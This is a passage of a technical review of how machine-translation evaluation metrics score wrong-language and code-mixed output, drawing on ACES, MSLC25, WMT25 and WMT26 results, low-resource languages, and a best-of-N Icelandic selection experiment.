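The ratings used to train a metric can have the same effect. In 2022 Amrhein and colleagues tested two versions of an early MetricX model built on the same network. On wrong-language text, the version trained only on direct assessments had a τ of 0.521, while the version also trained on MQM ratings, in which raters mark individual errors, had a τ of −0.126. The second version did better on a set of errors such as wrong numbers and names, with a τ of 0.677 compared with 0.493 for the first.

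The ACES test does not isolate language recognition, because its candidates differ in fluency as well as language. It is still more realistic than the German and Spanish test. When a translation model is weak in the requested language, a program may well have to choose between a clumsy candidate in that language and a fluent one in another. On ACES, CometKiwi-22 scored the wrong-language candidate higher about two times in three, and COMET-22 did so nearly half the time, even with a reference translation.

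The COMET-22 score needs careful interpretation because the 2022 paper reported a different one, −0.318. The most likely explanation is that the earlier scores came from the two-model competition entry and the later ones from the single model that most people download, although both papers describe COMET-22 as the two-model version. The GEMBA-MQM result may also be too harsh, because ACES counts ties as failures. The Canadian test counts them as successes, so a prompted model that often gives two texts the same score will look worse on ACES.

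ACES also includes examples whose wrong candidate is a copy of the source. This failure is common, since Qian and Scherrer found that much of the wrong-language output from current translation models is in the source language. Metrics that use a reference mostly scored the copy below the real translation, but some quality estimators, which use no reference, almost always scored it higher. Amrhein and colleagues found that many of the 2023 estimators did better than those of the year before.

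CometKiwi-22 still got the highest overall ACES score of 2023. The overall score gives mistranslations and omissions a weight of 5 but wrong-language errors a weight of only 1, on the grounds that language detection tools can find wrong-language errors and people editing the translation can easily spot them. This weighting is sensible if someone does check. But a developer who picks a metric by its overall score and uses it to select translations without supervision has no protection from wrong-language errors.

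### Text that is only partly in the wrong language

CometKiwi-22 usually penalized a switch in the middle of a sentence but did not penalize a complete switch to the wrong language. In the ten German segments, it scored the correct translation at least as high as the mixed text in eight cases, but it scored the all-Spanish text higher than the mixed text in nine. A program that chose translations by such scores would tend to keep an all-Spanish candidate over a half-German one.

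Knowles and colleagues repeated the comparison between mixed and wrong-language text with Spanish as the requested language and German as the wrong one. CometKiwi-22 scored the mix lower than the German text in seven cases out of ten, and COMET-22 did so in six. Both metrics seem to penalize mixing itself, whichever language is requested, and not just to favor Spanish.

A year later, in *MSLC25*, the same researchers (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tried a larger set, with Chinese as the requested language. They took 18 English news segments that already had Japanese and Chinese translations. They used the Japanese version as the source, the Chinese version as the reference and the original English as the wrong-language candidate. One of them, who is fluent in the languages, also wrote a mix of English and Chinese meant to carry the full meaning and resemble what bilingual speakers produce.

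| Metric | Uses a reference | Mix scored higher | All-English text scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT | No | 1 | 17 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 2 | 16 |
| Polycand-2 | No | 17 | 1 |
| mr7.2.1 | No | 18 | 0 |

The sample has only 18 segments, but the results are too lopsided to be explained by chance. The probability of a fair coin landing on a chosen side at least 17 times in 18 flips is about 1 in 14,000.

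In the 2025 results, neither a large language model nor a reference reliably solved the problem. MetricX-25, UvA-MT and mr7.2.1 all use versions of Google's Gemma 3. The metric mr7.2.1 prompts the model for a judgment, and it scored the mix higher every time. UvA-MT uses the model's probability for each token of the translation, and it scored the English higher almost every time. MetricX-25 is fine-tuned on human ratings and uses the reference, yet did little better. Polycand-2 is a COMET-style quality estimator that also takes two other systems' translations of the same source as input. If those are in Chinese, as they normally would be, they may indicate the target language, information that CometKiwi-22 lacks.

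The baseline metrics that use a reference, including COMET-22 and chrF, scored the mix higher in all 18 cases. COMET-22 had done so in only three out of ten in the German test. The researchers built the Chinese part of the mix from the reference, whereas the German part of the earlier mix came from a second translation. Matching words could explain the improvement, but so could the greater distance between English and Chinese, and the two tests don't separate these explanations.

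Prompted models are not consistent either. In a small 2024 test of Japanese-to-Chinese translation, GEMBA-ESA scored all-English text above a mix of Chinese, English and Japanese in all five segments, although it got all ten right in both European pairs. The model may have treated the untranslated Japanese in the mix as a more serious fault than the switch to English.

Supplying a language label may have no effect. Knowles and colleagues also gave the 2025 metrics 20 pairs of English sentences that differed only in British or American spelling, labelling them in turn as English, British English and American English. The label did not change which spelling scored higher with any of the three quality estimators tested. A metric might reasonably ignore spelling conventions and still respond to a Chinese label, but the researchers suspect that even the language code has little influence on most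 of these metrics.

### How mixed text should be scored

In 2024, Knowles and colleagues expected a good metric to rank the correct translation first, mixed-language text second and wrong-language text last. By 2025, they considered how to score mixed text an open question, and the answer probably depends on who will read the translation.

Suppose 60% of a text is in German and the rest is in Spanish. Someone who reads only German can use part of it but none of an all-Spanish version, so for this reader the mixed text should clearly score higher, as expected. Someone who reads both languages well can understand either version, and may find the all-Spanish text much less tiring than one that changes language every few words. For that reader, CometKiwi-22's higher score for the Spanish text is defensible. The languages matter too, since many Icelandic readers can cope with an English phrase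 but few with a Chinese one.

When the user has asked for a mix of Hindi and English, a translation entirely in English should lose points. *Code Mixologist*, a 2026 guide to building models for mixed language, recommends measuring the amount of mixing separately from the quality of the text. There are many valid ways to mix two languages, so how closely a translation matches one reference is weak evidence of its quality. A high amount of mixing doesn't prove quality either, because unnatural mixing can also score well on that measure.

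When someone asks for a German translation, a correct German one is a better answer than an equally good Spanish one, whichever of the two languages they read. Someone who reads only German cannot use the Spanish text. Someone who reads both gains nothing from the Spanish text that the German lacks, and didn't ask for it.

So CometKiwi-22 clearly erred in the six segments where it scored the Spanish text above the correct German one, but perhaps not in the nine where it scored the Spanish text above the mix. The 2025 test included only the second, more debatable comparison. Its result of 17 out of 18 is statistically much stronger than the six out of ten, but it doesn't show whether CometKiwi-22 would score English text above a good Chinese translation.

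ACES falls in between, because its wrong-language candidate may be the better translation. A Spanish reader might conceivably get more from polished Catalan than from garbled Spanish. This argument for preferring the wrong-language candidate is weaker for Czech and Polish, and it doesn't apply to languages as far apart as Icelandic and Chinese.

The hand-made mixes also differ from most unwanted code-switching. They alternate between languages throughout, while a translation model may insert a single foreign phrase and then return to the target language. In the 2024 study, Knowles and colleagues warn against assuming that their results extend to more natural mixing. Neither of their tests varies the amount of foreign text, so the tests can't show how much is needed to lower a metric's score, or at what point the score starts to rise again.

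### Poor output and smaller languages

All the wrong-language texts in these tests are good translations. To see how metrics score bad translations, Knowles and colleagues ran them on output from six versions of their own Japanese-to-Chinese systems, saved at successive points in training. On the 2024 test data, the earliest version had a BLEU score of 0.05 and the last had 23.12. Even people who don't read Chinese can tell that the earliest version's output is almost pure nonsense.

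In 2025, UvA-MT gave this near-nonsense about the same score as the strong systems entered at WMT25. CometKiwi-22 and MetricX-25 also had trouble ranking the weakest versions. The comparison with the WMT25 entries is rough, because the metrics scored the six versions as whole documents but the entries in shorter segments. This difference cannot explain the trouble ranking the six versions, since the metrics scored all of them as whole documents.

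This is the more worrying result for low-resource languages, because early translation systems for them often produce very poor text. A developer who trains a system on such a metric's scores could get misleading feedback when the system most needs to improve. The 2024 study found a milder version of the problem in GEMBA-ESA and XCOMET, which gave all the weak English-to-German systems very similar scores. It suggests that developers who expect low or middling quality choose a metric that separates weak systems more clearly.

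Most of the evidence comes from languages with plenty of data. The substitution tests use German, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian, Chinese and English, and ACES adds Hindi, Marathi, Catalan, Czech and Polish. Marathi and Catalan are the closest to low-resource, but the main ACES results report one figure for all six language combinations, so they don't show whether metrics do worse when the requested language is the smaller one. These tests remain the standard templates, and WMT listed ACES and MSLC25 among its examples when it invited new challenge sets for 2026.

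*XQ-MEval* (2026) extends constructed tests to Lao and Sinhala, along with seven larger languages. Its developers started from 102 English sentences with human translations and had GPT-4o insert one serious error at a time. One of the four error types is a phrase left in the source language, such as "Artibonite River" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. Native speakers removed faulty examples; most languages had two reviewers, but Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had one. They kept 1,623 examples of untranslated text, including 172 in Lao and 181 in Sinhala. The developers then combined up to five errors per translation to produce translations that should be equally bad across the nine languages.

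Both metrics scored translations with the same number of errors differently across the nine languages. With one error per translation, the standard deviation of COMET-22's average scores for each language was 2.51% of their mean, and with five errors it was 7.61%. For CometKiwi-22, it was 2.38% and 3.76%. At a COMET-22 score of about 0.83, 2.51% is roughly 0.02, nearly as large as the 0.025 drop in COMET-22 score for Russian text when Ukrainian was requested. This supports the prediction that equally good translations get different scores in different languages, although one serious error may not do the same damage in Lao as in German.

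The published results of *XQ-MEval* pool the four error types, so they don't show how much a stray English phrase lowers the score of a Lao or Sinhala translation, or whether the drop is smaller than for a German one.

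## Agreement with human ratings in low-resource languages

Researchers know what is wrong with each translation in a constructed test. Real output often has several faults at once, so they compare a metric's scores with human ratings of the whole translation. In the WMT25 evaluation task, Lavie and colleagues did this for 48 metrics and 16 language pairs, including English to Icelandic, Bhojpuri and Maasai. They used output from about 20 translation systems for each pair.

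### Two measures of agreement

The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, takes every pair of translation systems and compares how certain the human ratings and the metric are that one is better:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{\,\text{human}}_{ij}-p^{\,\text{metric}}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

K is the number of pairs. Each p comes from a significance test and is near 0 if system i is clearly better, near 1 if system j is, and about 0.5 if the scores don't clearly favor either. If the human ratings give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.30, the pair contributes 0.72. If the metric instead gave 0.98, favoring system j as strongly as the human ratings favor system i, the pair would contribute only 0.04.

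At segment level, the task's organisers compare each metric with the rater on every pair of translations of the same source. The metric's accuracy is the share of pairs where its scores match the rater's judgement that one translation is better or that the two are equally good. Metrics that score to several decimal places almost never produce exact ties, so the organisers count two scores as equal if they fall within a margin, which they choose for each metric to maximise its accuracy.

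The overall figure is the average of the two measures, with every language pair weighted equally. These are some of the results for the 14 pairs with reference translations:

| Metric | What it reads | Overall | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Translation, reference | 0.674 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Translation, reference | 0.672 | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source, translation | 0.672 | 0.811 | 0.533 |
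| GPT-4.1 | Source, translation | 0.669 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| BLEU | Translation, reference | 0.657 | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation, reference | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Claude 4 | Source, translation | 0.593 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation | 0.533 | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Source, translation | 0.505 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Source | 0.351 | 0.509 | 0.193 |

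The two Sentinel metrics are deliberately given only part of the input, to show how low a metric's score has to be before it means very little. Sentinel-src doesn't read the translation, so it gives every translation of a source the same score. Its system-level result of 0.509 is therefore what a metric gets without any information about the systems. CometKiwi-22 got 0.526, and its overall score was lower than that of Sentinel-cand, which reads the translation but not the source.

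CometKiwi-22 looks somewhat better on single segments. Sentinel-src always predicts a tie, so its score of 0.193 should be roughly the share of pairs that the raters scored equally. A metric that guessed at random and never predicted a tie would get half of the other pairs right, for a score of about 0.40. CometKiwi-22's 0.484 is not much higher, and chrF's 0.554 is not impressive either.

People also find these comparisons hard. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, compares ten professional annotators with a gold standard that experts made by revising the annotators' scores. On 651 pairs of translations between Chinese and English, the annotators agreed with the gold standard 54.7% of the time on average. The data and method differ from WMT25's, so 54.7% is not an upper limit for the metrics, but it suggests that a segment-level score near 0.55 is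 better than it looks.

Large language models led at system level but mostly did poorly on segments. Tied scores are a likely reason for the poor segment results. The organisers' prompt asked for a whole number and described what 0, 33, 66 and 100 mean, which makes a model more likely to give many translations the same score. The margin can turn a small difference into a tie, but it cannot break a tie. GEMBA-v2 combines ten judgments from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which should produce fewer ties, and it scored 0.533 on segments against 0.489 for GPT-4.1. Ties matter much less at system level because scores are averaged over a whole test set.

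Lavie and colleagues also calculated how far apart two systems' scores must be before there is an 80% chance that human raters would find a significant difference too. They did the same for the metric's own significance test:

| Metric | Difference needed for human ratings | Difference needed for the metric's own test |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.048 | 0.0046 |

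The first difference is about four times the second for chrF and COMET-22, and ten times for CometKiwi-22. A developer who relies on a significance test of CometKiwi-22 scores would therefore accept many improvements that human raters would not confirm.

### Why string matching came out ahead

In previous years, learned metrics had usually matched human ratings better than BLEU and chrF did. Many researchers considered the question settled, although the 2024 comparison covered only three language pairs, all between large languages.

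Lavie and colleagues call the 2025 result surprising and say it needs further analysis. They point out that they had chosen difficult source texts, that using paragraphs as segments left fewer segments per language pair, and that the translations varied more in quality than before.

Of these, the longer segments seem the most likely to hurt learned metrics in particular. COMET-22 was trained on ratings of single sentences, and it encodes a 100-word paragraph in a vector of the same size as it uses for a ten-word sentence, whereas chrF simply counts more characters. Having fewer segments makes every metric's result less certain but gives no obvious advantage to either learned or string-based metrics.

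chrF still led COMET-22 when the organisers replaced soft pairwise accuracy with an older measure based only on which system ranks higher. chrF went from 0.789 to 0.783 and COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.701, so the choice of measure did not cause the gap. Most of this system-level gap disappeared when the organisers left out translation systems that developers had probably tuned to metrics, but CometKiwi-22 stayed far behind chrF.

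The choice of segments may also have helped chrF. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This favours segments where chrF detects differences between the translations. The organisers don't discuss this effect, and its size is unknown.

The effect of reference quality is clearer. In some language pairs, including English to Icelandic and English to Estonian, raters ranked the human reference above every system. In others, including English to Russian and English to Chinese, the reference ranked in the middle or lower. From the first group to the second, chrF's system-level agreement with human ratings fell by 0.152, while COMET-22's fell by only 0.043. For several language models that use no reference, agreement rose by more than 0.15. So chrF is a good choice when a good reference is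 available, but many low-resource languages lack one.

YiSi-1, which came first at segment level and beat COMET-22 at both levels, uses a neural encoder, so the results don't show that neural networks are unsuited to this task. It compares the encoder's vectors for the words of the translation and the reference, and it wasn't trained on human ratings. For most languages its encoder was XLM-R, the same encoder family that COMET-22 uses. Its better results therefore suggest that COMET-22's difficulty comes from what it learned from the ratings or from reducing each text to one vector, and not from the encoder alone.

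### Icelandic, Bhojpuri and Maasai

String matching did particularly well in two of the smaller languages. The results by language pair include these for chrF and YiSi-1:

| Language pair | chrF, system | chrF, segment | YiSi-1, system | YiSi-1, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 0.893 | 0.730 | 0.900 | 0.721 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 0.847 | 0.665 | 0.845 | 0.672 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 0.847 | 0.625 | 0.838 | 0.595 |
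| English to Estonian | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.862 | 0.593 |
| Czech to German | 0.896 | 0.556 | 0.899 | 0.564 |
| English to Czech | 0.772 | 0.550 | 0.748 | 0.554 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.707 | 0.490 | 0.719 | 0.500 |

On single segments, chrF agreed with the Icelandic ratings on 73% of pairs, compared with 49% for Czech to Ukrainian. The more plausible explanation is that the translations into Icelandic differed more in quality, since counting characters is unlikely to suit Icelandic grammar that much better. When one translation is good and the other is nearly unusable, raters and almost any sensible metric can tell which is better. Agreement is harder to reach when most systems produce near-perfect text, because people themselves disagree about which translation is better.

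High agreement in a low-resource language is therefore partly a sign of weak translation systems. As these systems improve, chrF may lose some of its advantage.

The result also supports the organisers' cautious decision to use only chrF++ for Bhojpuri in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. The closely related metric chrF ranked the Bhojpuri systems more accurately than it ranked systems in the average language.

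For Maasai there was no such fallback. The reference translations were not ready when the evaluation began, so chrF, BLEU and COMET-22 could not take part. The organisers report Maasai together with Italian, the other language without references:

| Metric | Overall | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.638 | 0.764 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.611 | 0.725 | 0.496 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.548 | 0.583 | 0.514 |
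| Sentinel-cand | 0.542 | 0.593 | 0.492 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.501 | 0.517 | 0.485 |
| Sentinel-src | 0.417 | 0.501 | 0.333 |

At system level, CometKiwi-22 was in the same significance group as Sentinel-src, which doesn't use the translation at all. But Italian has abundant training text and Maasai has very little, so an average of the two is a poor measure of performance on either. GEMBA-v2's lead could come entirely from Italian.

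A separate task, in which metrics had to mark the erroneous text, gives figures for Maasai alone. The organisers scored each metric by how well its marked characters matched those of the first human rater, with half credit where the severity differed. A second human rater scored 93%, and the best metric scored 35%. The human raters could match this closely even though the correlation between Maasai raters' scores was 0.17, because they often marked entire segments as wrong but disagreed about how wrong they were. Two raters who both mark a whole paragraph will match almost perfectly, even if one gives it 5 points and the other 30.

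### Translations that raters scored near zero

A metric that is bad at ranking decent translations could still be useful if it detected the terrible ones. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could do this for translations from English into six languages. They called a translation catastrophic if the first rater gave it fewer than 10 points out of 100.

In three of these languages, some systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Some Bhojpuri translations mixed languages, and some Serbian translations used Latin script instead of the requested Cyrillic. These systems reached the human evaluation because the automatic filter detected no major problem with them.

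For each metric and language, the organisers looked for the cut-off score that best separated catastrophic translations from the rest. They measured success by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged translations that really were catastrophic) and recall R (the share of catastrophic translations that the metric flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A metric can get a fairly high F1 without any skill. If it flags every translation, its recall is 1 and its precision equals c, the share of all translations that are catastrophic, so

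$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

With ten catastrophic translations in every hundred, flagging everything earns 18%. With 61 in every hundred, it earns 76%.

Because the organisers chose each cut-off with the human ratings in hand, every metric had the option of flagging everything. No metric should therefore score below that level, and the lowest score in each language is an upper limit on what flagging everything would earn, apart from rounding. The last row of this table gives that limit:

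| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% | 24% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% | 19% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% | 14% |
| Sentinel-cand | 80% | 54% | 32% | 41% | 13% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% | 44% | 18% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% | 41% | 17% |
| Flagging everything, at most | 76% | 18% | 7% | 26% | 8% |

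The Arabic scores look high mainly because so many of the translations were catastrophic. Nearly 20 metrics scored exactly 76%, almost certainly because they flagged every translation, which implies that about 61% of the translations were catastrophic. CometKiwi-22 scored 84%, only eight points higher. For Bhojpuri, it scored 58%, at least 40 points above the score for flagging everything, so it clearly detected some of the catastrophic translations.

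Averaged over the six languages, only three automatic metrics agreed with human ratings better than CometKiwi-22. This is strange because CometKiwi-22, a quality estimator, scored Spanish text above a correct German translation in six cases out of ten.

The Sentinel results help explain this. Sentinel-cand, which sees neither the source nor a reference, scored 54% for Bhojpuri, so most of CometKiwi-22's result there could be achieved from the translation alone. Text that mixes languages looks odd whichever language the user asked for, and in eight of ten constructed cases CometKiwi-22 had also scored mixed German and Spanish text no higher than the correct German. CometKiwi-22 could have produced both results without knowing the target language.

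The selection of systems for human evaluation may have made chrF look worse than it is. The organisers used chrF++ alone to select the Bhojpuri systems, so systems with errors that chrF++ easily detects were less likely to reach the raters, and chrF was tested on the failures that remained. CometKiwi-22 did not have this disadvantage because it was not used to select the Bhojpuri systems. In Icelandic, where the organisers used learned metrics in the selection, chrF and CometKiwi-22 both scored 41%.

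chrF's score of only 17% on Serbian is harder to explain, because chrF gives almost no points to Latin text when the reference is in Cyrillic and so should have flagged every such translation. Perhaps the raters gave many Latin translations reasonable scores, since Serbian readers use both alphabets, and chrF therefore raised many false alarms. Or perhaps most of the catastrophic Serbian translations failed for other reasons. The ratings don't include the reasons for low scores, so the published results aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

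The same uncertainty applies to all the languages. The analysis counts any translation that scores below 10 as catastrophic, whether it is in the wrong language, leaves out half the text or is nonsense, so it does not measure how well a metric recognises wrong-language output.

So the WMT25 analysis mostly does not contradict the constructed tests. CometKiwi-22 tends to give low scores to visibly broken or mixed text, but it can give high scores to fluent text entirely in another language. The WMT25 analysis contains plenty of broken or mixed text and an unknown amount of fluent text in the wrong language. CoDrift, another WMT25 test set, provides similar evidence. It contains 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, and Lavie and colleagues report that quality estimators such as CometKiwi and MetricX often give them high scores.

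Even the 58% would be hard to achieve in practice. The organisers chose the best cut-off using the human ratings, which a developer working on Bhojpuri would rarely have. A cut-off borrowed from another language could be badly wrong, because learned metrics score equally good translations differently across languages.

XCOMET-XXL, a learned metric that marks errors as well as giving a score, had an error-marking recall of 3.4% in Bhojpuri, compared with 54% for the second human rater. In Icelandic, also a low-resource language, its recall was 28%, compared with 40% for the second rater. The Bhojpuri figures cover errors of every type, so they don't directly measure unwanted code-switching either.

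### Ratings from Sub-Saharan Africa

Low-resource languages can differ greatly from one another, so ratings for Icelandic and Bhojpuri are weak evidence about most African languages. SSA-MTE, a test set that Lavie and colleagues included in the WMT25 task, has 12,768 human ratings of how well translations preserve meaning. It covers 11 pairings of an African language with English, French or Portuguese, and its translations come from six commercial and open-source systems.

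Most metrics had a Spearman correlation with these ratings below 0.4, which the organisers treat as the start of medium agreement. For translation from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, correlations dropped to about 0.1, so the metrics gave almost no information about which of two translations was better.

chrF performed about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest learned metric entered. This modifies the lesson of the main WMT25 results. In Icelandic and Bhojpuri, chrF agreed well with human ratings. In the African languages, it merely matched a learned metric that did poorly. A developer who falls back on chrF because the learned metrics are untested may be choosing between two bad instruments.

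The wide spread also fits Falcão and colleagues' finding that COMET-22 agreed with human ratings much less for Hausa than for Icelandic. Hausa is far from the worst case among African languages, because COMET-22's encoder was at least trained on Hausa text.

### The 2026 results

WMT repeated the comparison in 2026 and presented the findings in Budapest that October. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists them under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Tencent's team reproduces the averages for eight language pairs in *Hy-MT3*:

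| Metric | Uses a reference | Overall | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.828 | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.746 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.736 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.575 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Large language models now lead on single segments as well. The models are newer, but the organisers also changed the measure. Raters in 2026 saw three translations on one screen, and the new measure correlates the differences between the translations' human scores with the differences between their metric scores. A tie used to count as a mistake but now counts as a difference of zero, which should help models that give round numbers. The 2025 and 2026 figures are therefore not comparable, and the rise in CometKiwi-22's system-level score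 does not reflect an improvement in the metric, which has not changed since 2022.

Comparisons within 2026 are safer. chrF and COMET-22 were nearly level, with COMET-22 slightly better at the segment level and chrF slightly better at the system level. COMET-22 did not regain its old lead in this second year of data, so the 2025 result was not entirely a fluke. CometKiwi-22 was again far behind both.

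The references had changed too. WMT (2026) explains that they were either machine translations that people had corrected or texts that a program had generated and selected. A system may match such a reference closely because it resembles the one that produced the first draft. This could distort chrF and COMET-22 scores in either direction, while the language models, which used no reference, were unaffected.

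Cohere's *North Small Translate* uses a language model as judge instead of XCOMET or MetricX, citing the WMT25 findings as the reason. Those findings were weak support for rejecting XCOMET's scores, because in 2025 XCOMET took part only in the task of marking errors. The 2026 figures support the decision better, because XCOMET-XXL scored below chrF at both levels.

The averages are of limited use for low-resource languages. The eight pairs include English to Icelandic and English to Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, but also Czech to German and Chinese to Japanese. WMT added English to Ladin and English to Ligurian, two small languages of Italy, to the full list of 21 pairs, but neither pair is among the eight. A language model could reach 0.83 overall by doing very well in Japanese, German and Indonesian while doing much worse in Northern Sámi.

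## The best-of-N experiment in English to Icelandic

A metric's average agreement with human ratings poorly predicts what happens when a program uses the metric to choose translations. In September 2025, four researchers published an experiment on how best-of-N selection affects translation quality as N grows. Selection generally improved quality in six well-resourced language pairs, but in the seventh pair, English to Icelandic, the selected translations often switched into other languages, notably Chinese.

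### How the experiment worked

The researchers generated the translations with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models from Alibaba. They used five sizes, from 3 billion (3B) to 72 billion (72B) parameters, the weights a network learns in training. The source texts came from the 2024 WMT test set. The models translated from English into Icelandic, Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and Russian, and from Japanese into Chinese.

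For each source text x, the program sampled N candidates. N doubled step by step from 1 to 1,024. CometKiwi-22 scored every candidate, and the program kept the best:

$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; \text{CometKiwi}(x, y)$$

At N = 1, the result is an ordinary single translation because there are no other candidates. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so each token was drawn with the probability the model assigned it. If a model gives a Chinese token a 1% chance at some point in an Icelandic sentence, about one in a hundred candidates that reach that point will contain it.

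The prompt to Qwen2.5 specified natural, fluent Icelandic without commentary, but CometKiwi-22 received no information about the target language.

The researchers' published prompt template puts the source text where the model's reply would normally go, instead of in the user's message. This may only be a mistake in the write-up. If they ran the experiment that way, the models may have translated somewhat worse than they could have. But they used the same template for every language, so it can't by itself explain why the results for Icelandic and Japanese were so different.

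The researchers judged the selected translations with metrics other than the one used to select them, which is the usual precaution against metric interference. They used the string-matching metrics BLEU and chrF++ and several learned metrics, some with a reference and some without.

### Where selection helped

In the well-resourced pairs, scores on the learned metrics generally rose with N. Human raters confirmed the improvement for English to Japanese. Compared with single translations, selection raised the 3B model's average rating from 45.71 to 62.24 and the 72B model's from 69.42 to 74.58. For the 3B model, selection therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the two models' single translations.

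Closing the gap between a small model and a large one with best-of-N selection takes a lot of computation. A 72B model needs roughly 24 times as much computation per token as a 3B model, so a small model that generates more than 24 candidates uses more computation than the large model does for one translation. The researchers found that a larger model was usually the better choice for the same amount of computation. They also reported that best-of-N selection could outperform some systems trained by reinforcement learning on a quality estimator's scores, and recommended best-of-N as a standard baseline.

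The Japanese ratings show that people also prefer the translations selected by CometKiwi-22 score when most candidates are in the right language and the metric can distinguish between them. Selecting translations by this metric therefore isn't enough to explain the problem in Icelandic.

At high N, BLEU and chrF++ fell slightly even in well-resourced pairs where people judged the translations to be better. A quality estimator scores translations without using the reference, so it can select a good paraphrase that shares less text with the reference. A fall in these scores alone therefore doesn't show that translations have got worse.

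### Two kinds of metric, two directions

In Icelandic, BLEU and chrF++ fell substantially as N grew for every model except the 72B one, while all the learned metrics rose steadily. A developer who looked only at the learned metrics would have concluded that more candidates meant better Icelandic. After inspecting the outputs, the researchers attributed the fall in BLEU and chrF++ to the models often mixing in other languages, such as Chinese.

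The 72B model is an exception. It came from the same family and used the same prompt and selection method, so the selection method alone can't explain the other models' results. The 72B model most likely writes better Icelandic, which gave CometKiwi-22 some decent Icelandic candidates to choose from. It may also switch languages less often. The string-matching scores can't distinguish these two explanations, and both could be true.

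Scores from metrics that use an Icelandic reference also rose. A reference helps to keep Chinese out when the candidates include a decent translation in the target language, but if a model's Icelandic is so bad that it conveys almost nothing, a switch to Chinese can still raise the score. When Zouhar and colleagues requested Russian, COMET-22 gave faithful Chinese text a higher average score than unrelated Russian sentences, though a much lower one than correct Russian.

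Using different metrics for selection and evaluation was a sensible precaution, but it works only if the metrics have different weaknesses. One of the metrics whose scores kept rising for Icelandic was ReMedy, which is trained on human preferences between pairs of translations. *Remedy* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports a τ of 0.31 for the wrong-language examples in ACES, its lowest result among ten categories of error. ReMedy therefore scored the right-language candidate higher about two times in three, which is better than COMET-22 but not reliable enough to be a safeguard. All the neural metrics in that comparison did poorly on these examples, according to the paper because the wrong-language translations have the right meaning.

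### One sentence at six values of N

The researchers printed one Icelandic example in full. Its source is about the oversight of jails. The writer argues that oversight is not only for the benefit of prisoners, and that an oversight office can help overburdened jail systems with advice, including on policies that keep staff safe and reduce reoffending. These are the candidates that won at each N, with their CometKiwi-22 scores:

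| N | Score | Selected text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | Icelandic-looking nonsense |
| 4 | 0.311 | Icelandic-looking nonsense |
| 16 | 0.357 | Nonsense that includes the English words "Task force" with an Icelandic-looking ending |
| 64 | 0.361 | Nonsense, except that it opens with something like "The control is not only for" |
| 256 | 0.414 | Nonsense with a long, accurate Chinese clause in the middle |
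| 1,024 | 0.804 | An almost complete Chinese translation |

The winning translations at N = 1 and N = 4 are nonsense. The one at N = 1 mixes real Icelandic words, such as those for "not", "and" and "which", with invented ones, and its first sentence ends with the word for "machine". The first sentence at N = 4 ends with what seems to be a made-up compound containing the word for "birds". The source has nothing to do with machines or birds.

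Meaningful fragments start to appear at N = 16 and N = 64, but they are already in other languages. The N = 64 text, for example, uses the Polish word "tylko" ("only"). The output therefore began moving away from Icelandic before any Chinese appeared, when the score had hardly changed.

At N = 256, the winning output switches to Chinese in the middle of a word. The Chinese translates the end of the source fairly exactly: providing the support and advice needed, including wise policies that promote staff safety and lower the rate of reoffending. The output then returns to Icelandic-looking nonsense. The Chinese clause conveys more of the source than the four earlier winners combined, but the score is only 0.053 higher than at N = 64.

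The winner at N = 1,024 consists of the letters "Af" followed by 70 Chinese characters and some punctuation. The first sentence has a "neither" with no "nor", and the word for "smart" in "smart policies" is normally used for smart devices, but someone who reads Chinese would understand nearly all of what the English writer meant. The score rose from 0.414 to 0.804 in this last step, which accounts for 77% of the whole rise from N = 1.

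### What the estimator got right

CometKiwi-22 gave the Icelandic nonsense low scores. Every winner up to N = 256 scored below the averages that Zouhar and colleagues found for blank lines and unrelated sentences in German-to-English translation, while the Chinese text scored slightly above their average for a real system. These comparisons are rough because the language pairs differ. The order in the table is about right as a ranking of how much of the source each text conveys, and it is wrong only because the user asked for Icelandic.

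The usual score level for each language pair can't explain much of the jump either. Even a metric that fully reproduced the average human scores would score Chinese only about 0.11 higher, while the jump at the last step was 0.389. Most of that jump must come from the text itself, which suddenly began to make sense at that step.

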